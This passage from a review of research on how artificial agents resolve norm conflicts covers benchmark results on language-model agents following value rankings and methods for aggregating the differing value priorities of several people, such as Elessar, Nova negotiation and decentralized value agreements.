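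Fourteen models ranked values in broadly similar ways. On an inventory of five moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11 of them and authority or purity came last for 10. The ranking also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. One change of harness moved conformity from seventh to second place in Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking on another inventory. A test of the model alone therefore can't establish the priorities of an agent built on it.

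The benchmark then tested explicit instructions. Three agents each received a target ranking of the five moral values, chosen to differ as much as possible from their usual one. In one condition the ranking was part of the prompt in a simple harness. In the other it was a "skill", a package of instructions embedded in a more elaborate harness. These are the numbers of values, out of five, that ended up at exactly the target rank:

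| Agent | Ranking in the prompt | Ranking in a skill, best harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.3 | 3.7 |

(The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow from the averages and the other two agents' results.) A random ordering of five values puts one in the right place on average, so the prompts achieved little by this measure. But counting exact ranks doesn't count partial success, such as when the prompt moved care from fifth to second place for GPT-5.4, where the target was first.

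Skills worked much better for two of the agents. For the third, they didn't change the number of exact matches, but they affected how strongly it acted on some values. Purity was first in Claude Sonnet 4.6's target ranking. Its purity score stayed at 6.11 with the prompt but rose from 3.50 to 9.17 with a skill in the Claude Code harness.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward skills, because each agent's result with a skill is the best from three harnesses, while the prompt was tested in only one. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the skill itself. The rankings also summarize many tasks, so GPT-5.4 could match its target order perfectly and still favor a lower-ranked value in many individual conflicts, which the lexicographic rule in its instructions forbids.

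### Guarantees and encouragement

The methods differ in how much a designer can rely on them:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with suspension costs (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | An expected cost of suspended norms at or near the minimum, if the agent knows the probabilities | Compliance with any particular norm |
| Ordered restraining bolts (Neufeld and colleagues) | The fewest discounted violations in order of rank, if the agent learns an optimal policy | Compliance before learning is complete |
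| Violations first, reward second (Alcaraz) | No reward outweighs a difference in estimated violations, if the margin is zero | Accuracy of the estimates |
| Learned reasons with a shield (Dargasz) | The shield blocks actions that it recognises as forbidden | Success in rescues, and a sensible order of reasons |
| Training with a moral cost (Rosen and colleagues) | Nothing about the ranking | Respect for the ranking |
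| Rankings in prompts or skills (*Agent-ValueBench*) | Nothing | Respect for the ranking |

The restraining bolts give the strongest guarantee, but they require the most demanding computation and have so far worked only on toy maps. Language-model agents can attempt a far wider range of tasks, but their priorities have only been measured, and the measurements may not carry over to another harness. A designer who wants such an agent never to break a certain prohibition could borrow the idea of a shield and place a check between the agent and its tools. That would work for a rule such as "do not open this calendar", because a program can recognise a violation from a single action. It would help much less with "do not be rude", because the check would have to judge what counts as rude.

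Even a full guarantee applies only to the norms and priorities as the designer wrote them. The taxi that waited until evening, for example, fully satisfied its formal norms. The expected number of violations is also a poor measure of how any one person is affected. An agent may minimize its total interruptions by always interrupting the same two people.

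## Whose value priorities count when agents or their users disagree?

So far the agent has had one set of priorities to follow. But an agent often acts for several people who rank values differently, and its actions affect others who had no part in setting it up. Whose priorities should count matters in practice only if people's values affect how they want norm conflicts settled, and there is some evidence that they do.

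### Do values predict what people want?

In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) studied software that lets families share their locations. In one scenario, a father, Paul, wants to know when his eight-year-old daughter Mary gets to the park, so he asks her to share her location whenever she is there. He also has a meeting, so he asks her not to share it with him between 3 and 5 p.m. If Mary is at the park at 4, her app cannot comply with both requests.

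The model predicts which request Paul would rather keep. He first divides a pie chart among five values to show how much each matters to him in general. He then makes a similar chart for each request, showing how much it supports each value. For every value, the model computes

|c₂ − g| − |c₁ − g|

where g is the value's share in his general chart, and c₁ and c₂ are its shares in the charts for the two requests. A positive result favours the first request. Kayal and colleagues give this example:

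| Value | General chart | Request 1 | Request 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Independence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Responsibility | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The paper prints 0.2 for safety, but its formula gives 0.1. Three values favour the first request and one favours the second. A regression then estimates how much weight to give each value's result.

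The model selects the request whose chart most resembles the user's own, so unusually strong support for safety counts as a mismatch. A lexicographic choice would instead keep the second request, because safety is the user's top value and that request supports it far more. A weighted sum would also keep the second request, by 0.23 to 0.21. A different formula might have predicted people's choices better.

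In the experiment, 396 people recruited online played a parent or an eight-year-old child and wrote requests for eight scenarios each. When two of their requests conflicted, they used a slider to show which they preferred. This produced 1,067 conflicts. Participants favoured the later request 65.5 percent of the time, and they favoured obligations to share over prohibitions 62.9 percent of the time. The models, which also adjusted for differences between participants, predicted these choices as follows:

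| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Order of the requests | 68.4% |
| Order and values | 75.1% |
| Order and norm type | 77.6% |
| Order, norm type and values | 77.9% |

Compared with order alone, values explained about 6 percent more of the variation in people's choices and norm type about 7 percent more, which are small to medium effects. Once the model included norm type, values added at most 2 percent. That improvement is statistically significant, but it amounts to about three more correct predictions out of 1,067. Norm type may already provide some of the same information, since requests to share a location probably tend to serve safety, and requests not to share it probably tend to serve privacy.

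Participants largely agreed about which values each request supported. The predictions were no worse when they used the group's average charts for the requests instead of each person's own. A designer could therefore ask a small panel which values each norm serves, and ask each user only for their general priorities.

The study is limited because the same participant wrote both requests, so every conflict was between one person's own wishes. Paul's preferences decided the case, and Mary's preferences about her own location played no part. The participants were also adults imagining family life. The later request always appeared on the right of the slider, which may have exaggerated the effect of order.

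### Same norms, different obligations

Suppose Joan's assistant and Karl's assistant both reach the blocked doorway with documents for the meeting. Norms T and C apply to both. Joan ranks timeliness first and Karl ranks civility first, so the five-step procedure requires Joan's assistant to push through and Karl's to wait. These obligations are consistent because they belong to different agents. But someone who knows only the norms can't predict what an assistant will do, and predictability is one of the reasons for having norms.

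It is harder to say what a single assistant should do if Joan and Karl share it. If they provide only rankings, there is nothing to average, and a vote between two people is tied. Suppose they provide weights instead. Joan puts 0.8 on timeliness and 0.2 on civility, and Karl does the reverse. With the original scores for the doorway, the actions are worth the following to them:

| Action | Joan | Karl | Average | Lower score | Product |
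|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push through | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Briefly excuse itself | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

Averaging requires the brief excuse. So does the maximin rule when applied to people instead of values, a fairness rule that picks the action with the highest score for whoever is worse off. The Nash product (last column), a rule from bargaining theory that multiplies people's scores together, also selects the excuse. A majority vote on favourite actions is still tied.

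The rules diverge as more people share the assistant. Suppose everyone who joins has Joan's weights, and Karl remains the only person who puts civility first. The agent must push through once the number of people on Joan's side reaches:

- 2 under majority voting
- 3 under averaging
- 5 under the Nash product

Under the fairness rule, each person who agrees with Joan gets 0.62 instead of 0.80 so that Karl gets 0.68 instead of 0.20, even if a thousand people agree with her. People will disagree about whether this result is admirable or absurd.

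Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people which compromises they find best. In one scenario, three equally large groups stand to save money on medical visits. One proposal saves them $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saves each group $51. The first has the larger total savings, but the second has the larger product of the three savings. When one option had the larger total and another had the larger product, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product.

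The fairness rule would also choose $51 for everyone, so this example doesn't support the product rule over the fairness rule. Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to protecting the worst-off group. They also found that, in scenarios generated with random numbers, maximising the total and maximising the product led to different proposals only about 17 percent of the time.

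### An agent that considers everyone affected

*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a personal agent that takes account of everyone its action affects, not only its user. The example is again a location-sharing app. Frank, a student, has promised his mother Grace that he will share his location when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to reveal Harold's location publicly. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold cares most about privacy.

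The agent scores every sharing policy on each value for each person. It then calculates a weighted loss for each of these scores:

loss = weight × (best score − this policy's score) / (best score − worst score)

S is the sum of a policy's losses and R is its largest single loss. The agent rescales S and R to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R)

A low S is good for the group as a whole, and a low R spares anyone a very large loss. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest Q if it is clearly ahead, and otherwise may choose any policy that comes close. With k = 0.5 the results are:

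| Share with | Frank's losses | Harold's losses | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The agent shares the location with Grace only, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's prohibition. Sharing with everyone has the lowest total loss, so the outcome depends on how much the designer cares about large individual losses. If k were above 0.75, the agent would share with everyone.

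Ajmeri and colleagues present R as a measure of fairness, following John Rawls's principle of improving the position of the worst off. But R is the largest loss on any single value, and a person can lose on several. When the agent shares with Grace only, Frank loses 2 on pleasure, 2 on recognition and 1 on security, and R includes only one of the 2s. If R compared each person's total loss, the worst-off person would lose 5 under this policy and 4 if the agent shared with everyone, so the fairness term would favour sharing with everyone.

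To test the method, Ajmeri and colleagues surveyed 58 university students about their privacy attitudes and used the answers to create 580 simulated users. These users moved among eight places, such as a library, an airport and a drug rehabilitation centre, and their agents chose how widely to share their locations. The alternatives to Elessar were to follow the agent's own user, to choose the most restrictive policy that anyone wanted, or to choose the most popular one:

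| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Own user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Fairness here is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period. Elessar also had the best worst-case experience and the highest fairness in three further societies, one where most people were cautious about privacy, one where most were conscientious and one where most were casual. Majority choice had a slightly higher average experience than Elessar in the casual society (1.387 against 1.383). The most restrictive strategy was worst on all three measures in every society, including the cautious one, so maximum privacy is not a safe default for a group.

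These results depend on how the researchers turned survey answers into numbers. They assumed that a user's experience is best under the policy the user preferred and gets worse the further the chosen policy is from it. Elessar uses numbers of this kind to make its choices, so it has an advantage when they are also used to evaluate it. In the simulation, the method protects the worst-off user as intended, but real users might not feel fairly treated.

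### Negotiating the norms

When people with different priorities will face the same conflict repeatedly, they can settle it by agreeing on a better norm. Software can search for norms that fit a given value system, but these people have different ones. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) lets agents bargain over the norms on their behalf.

In their example, a government agency cares most about national security and a hospital about patient privacy. The negotiation can go like this:

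1. The agency proposes that all its staff may read patient records.
2. The hospital turns this authorisation into a prohibition.
3. The agency restores the authorisation, but only for cases of national security.
4. The hospital accepts that condition and limits access to a single officer.

Each reply revises the previous offer by changing the norm's type, conditions or content, or who it applies to. An agent scores a revision by adding the weights of the values that the revision serves better and subtracting the weights of those it serves worse. The agent starts by asking for what it most wants and concedes more as the deadline approaches. Among equally good offers, it picks the one most similar to the other side's last offer.

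Joan's and Karl's agents could bargain over norm C in the same way. Joan's agent proposes that assistants may interrupt any conversation, and Karl's agent replies with a complete ban. Joan's agent then limits the permission to conversations that block the way to a meeting, and Karl's agent limits it further to assistants carrying a document for that meeting. The result is close to the exception a careful designer would have written, but both sides have agreed to it.

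Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova on 16 computer science students, who played the government agency while a software agent played the hospital. Each student negotiated with Nova and with a simpler agent that conceded one step at a time, regardless of how much time was left. Seven students had to seek unrestricted access, and the other nine could accept conditions.

| Measure | Unrestricted access: Nova | Simpler agent | Conditions allowed: Nova | Simpler agent |
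|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both sides' scores (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.7 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| Student's rating (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

Students who could accept conditions rated their agreements with Nova significantly higher, and found Nova more collaborative and easier to understand. Scores and rounds did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but with so few students, only a large difference would have been significant.

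In each group, three students failed to reach an agreement with the simpler agent. If those failures were scored as zero, the agreements students did reach with it averaged about 0.49 and 0.50, the same as with Nova. Nova therefore seems to reach agreements more often, but not better ones. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the agreements are fair to both sides, because an average of 0.50 could come from one side scoring 0.9 and the other 0.1.

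### Learning what a society values

All these methods require people's priorities. Few people can state them as numbers, but software can infer weights from their choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, argue that a single value system can misrepresent a diverse society, so their method learns several, one for each group of similar people. They applied it to real choices between train routes and checked whether the groups reflected people's reasons for travelling, such as business or shopping.

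The method assumes that people agree on how well each option serves each value and differ only in how much the values matter. Participants compare pairs of options, first on each value separately and then overall. If A(e) is a group's weighted score for option e, the model predicts that a member will prefer e to e′ with probability

exp(A(e)) / (exp(A(e)) + exp(A(e′)))

Software adjusts the scores and weights to fit the comparisons and puts each person in the group whose weights best match their choices. More groups fit people better but are harder to use, so the method balances representativeness against conciseness. It measures representativeness as the average share of a person's comparisons that their group's weights reproduce, and conciseness as the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree.

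Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to whole courses of action. Their method also learns a policy for each group and asks for further comparisons as it learns. They tested it on simulated people whose true weights they knew. In one environment, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives above all else, with five sets of weights among them. In the other, 28 drivers balanced reaching a destination, safety and comfort, with 14 sets of weights.

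The method reproduced 96.8 percent of the firefighters' comparisons and 90.8 percent of the drivers', compared with 92.2 and 89.0 percent for an existing algorithm. It usually found four groups of firefighters and four to six groups of drivers, so merging 14 value systems into about five lost fairly little accuracy. The two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5 percent of comparisons in both environments, so even fewer groups might have been enough.

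Some groups with different weights ended up with the same policy, which is expected because many different weights can require the same action, as they do in the doorway. A more serious weakness is that the software's learned definition of comfort matched only 75 percent of the drivers' comparisons on that value. An inaccurate definition of comfort also makes the estimate of how much a driver cares about it unreliable. Real people might also disagree about what counts as comfortable or civil, whereas the simulated drivers all shared the same definitions.

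### Agreement without a central authority

Learning people's values shows where they differ but doesn't get them to agree. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), each agent starts with its own value weights, its own view of how well each option serves each value, and confidence bounds that set how much difference it will tolerate. Agents link to others whose value systems are close enough. Each agent then repeatedly moves towards its neighbours but is also drawn back towards its own starting position. Linked agents converge on a shared value system, and those too far apart form separate groups. The process doesn't require a central server to collect everyone's values.

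Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on the estimated value systems of 876 participants in a Dutch municipality's consultation on energy policy. The tightest bounds produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser ones produced 8, 3 and finally 1. With eight groups, the option of becoming the country's sustainable energy provider ranked first in one group and last in another, a difference that a single agreement would have hidden.

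They also used data from 36 countries in the European Values Study on religion, divorce and adoption by same-sex couples. Medium bounds split the countries into two groups. Most Eastern European countries, along with Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and most Western European countries leaned towards permissiveness. Each country counted as one agent, so these groups don't show anything about minorities within a country.

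In both cases, people or countries were generally closer to their group's agreement than to a single agreement for everyone, whether that single agreement maximised total utility or protected the worst off. This is largely to be expected, because a smaller group's agreement can fit its members more closely, and an agreement for a group of one fits perfectly. The confidence bounds also came from the distances between value systems, not from asking people how far they would compromise.

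Another problem is that the bounds should limit how far an agreement can depart from an agent's original values, but the procedure checks only how close linked agents' values are to each other at each step. In a chain where each agent's values are close to the next agent's, all the agents could converge on the middle, leaving those at the ends much further from their original values than their bounds allow.

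Separate agreements help when separate decisions are possible, as when a municipality adopts different policies in different areas. They don't help an assistant that Joan and Karl share. If both are flexible enough to form a group, they converge on a timeliness weight of 0.5 and the assistant excuses itself. If not, each forms a group of one and the assistant still has to choose between them.

### Revising norms or reconsidering values

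If the same conflict keeps returning, the norms may no longer fit the people they govern. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) defines a system of people, organisations and agents as in equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned. Members can then follow the norms without acting against their values. When norms and values diverge persistently, the organisation can revise the norms or the members can reflect on their values.

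In the doorway example, one interruption would not justify a change. If assistants interrupt every week and people complain, the office could add an exception to norm C. Or Joan might realise that a five-minute delay rarely matters and give timeliness less weight. Reflection can also reveal a preference that someone didn't know they had until they had to act on it.

Ajmeri and colleagues identify several problems that a working system would have to solve. It needs measures of misalignment that distinguish people who comply because they agree with a norm from those who comply because they fear punishment. It has to estimate the tipping points at which changing values should trigger new norms or new norms change people's values. It also has to revise norms quickly enough to replace outdated ones, but slowly enough that people can still coordinate.

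The proposal is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiment to show that such a system would reach equilibrium. Perfect alignment is not clearly desirable either. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that near-equilibrium may be enough and that some disobedience can be healthy. An organisation could also reach equilibrium by persuading a minority to give up its values, which would count as success on any measure that only compares values with norms. Ajmeri and colleagues want reflection to respect autonomy and pluralism, but it is still unclear how to ensure this.

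### Context, minorities and exaggeration

A person's priorities can change with the situation. Joan may put timeliness first for a board meeting and civility first for a birthday party. Even within Kayal and colleagues' experiment, participants' general charts before and after the tasks agreed only moderately, and privacy was the least stable value. Elessar stores preferences with a context, so Frank can prefer recognition to privacy at a maths competition but not elsewhere. This requires users to answer more questions and the agent to recognise which context it is in. An agent that ignores context may mistake a change of situation for a change of values.

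The objection about minorities is strongest when the same people lose every time. If four people on Joan's side share the assistant with Karl, both majority voting and averaging make it push through at every blocked doorway, and Karl never gets his way. Elessar's fairness measure can detect this because it compares people's experiences over time. An agent could take turns, waiting at one doorway in five, though it would still interrupt the people at the other four. The fairness rule protects Karl on every occasion, but it gives any one person with unusual preferences a lot of power over the group.

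That power gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the Times Square example, Harold puts a weight of 4 on privacy. If his true weight were 1, the agent would share the location with everyone, but he could prevent this by claiming any weight above 3. Giving everyone a fixed number of points wouldn't stop him, because the policies don't differ on his other values, so he could move points from those to privacy without losing anything.

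Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' formula is even more sensitive, because it makes agents with extreme weights much more reluctant to change them. If Joan reports a timeliness weight of 0.95 instead of 0.8 and the two agents still link up, the agreed weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.90, and the assistant must push through. The Nash product rules out one kind of exaggeration, since multiplying all of one's own scores by ten doesn't change which option wins. But Karl could still make the assistant wait by claiming that the excuse is worth only 0.2 to him and pushing through 0.01.

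Taking the median of the reported weights removes much of the incentive to exaggerate, because someone whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by reporting a higher weight. However, Karl's weight has no effect once two people side with Joan, so using the median makes the minority problem worse. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri and colleagues accept that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones and suggest further safeguards such as sanctions. Sanctions for exaggeration would be hard to apply, because nobody else can check how much Harold really minds.
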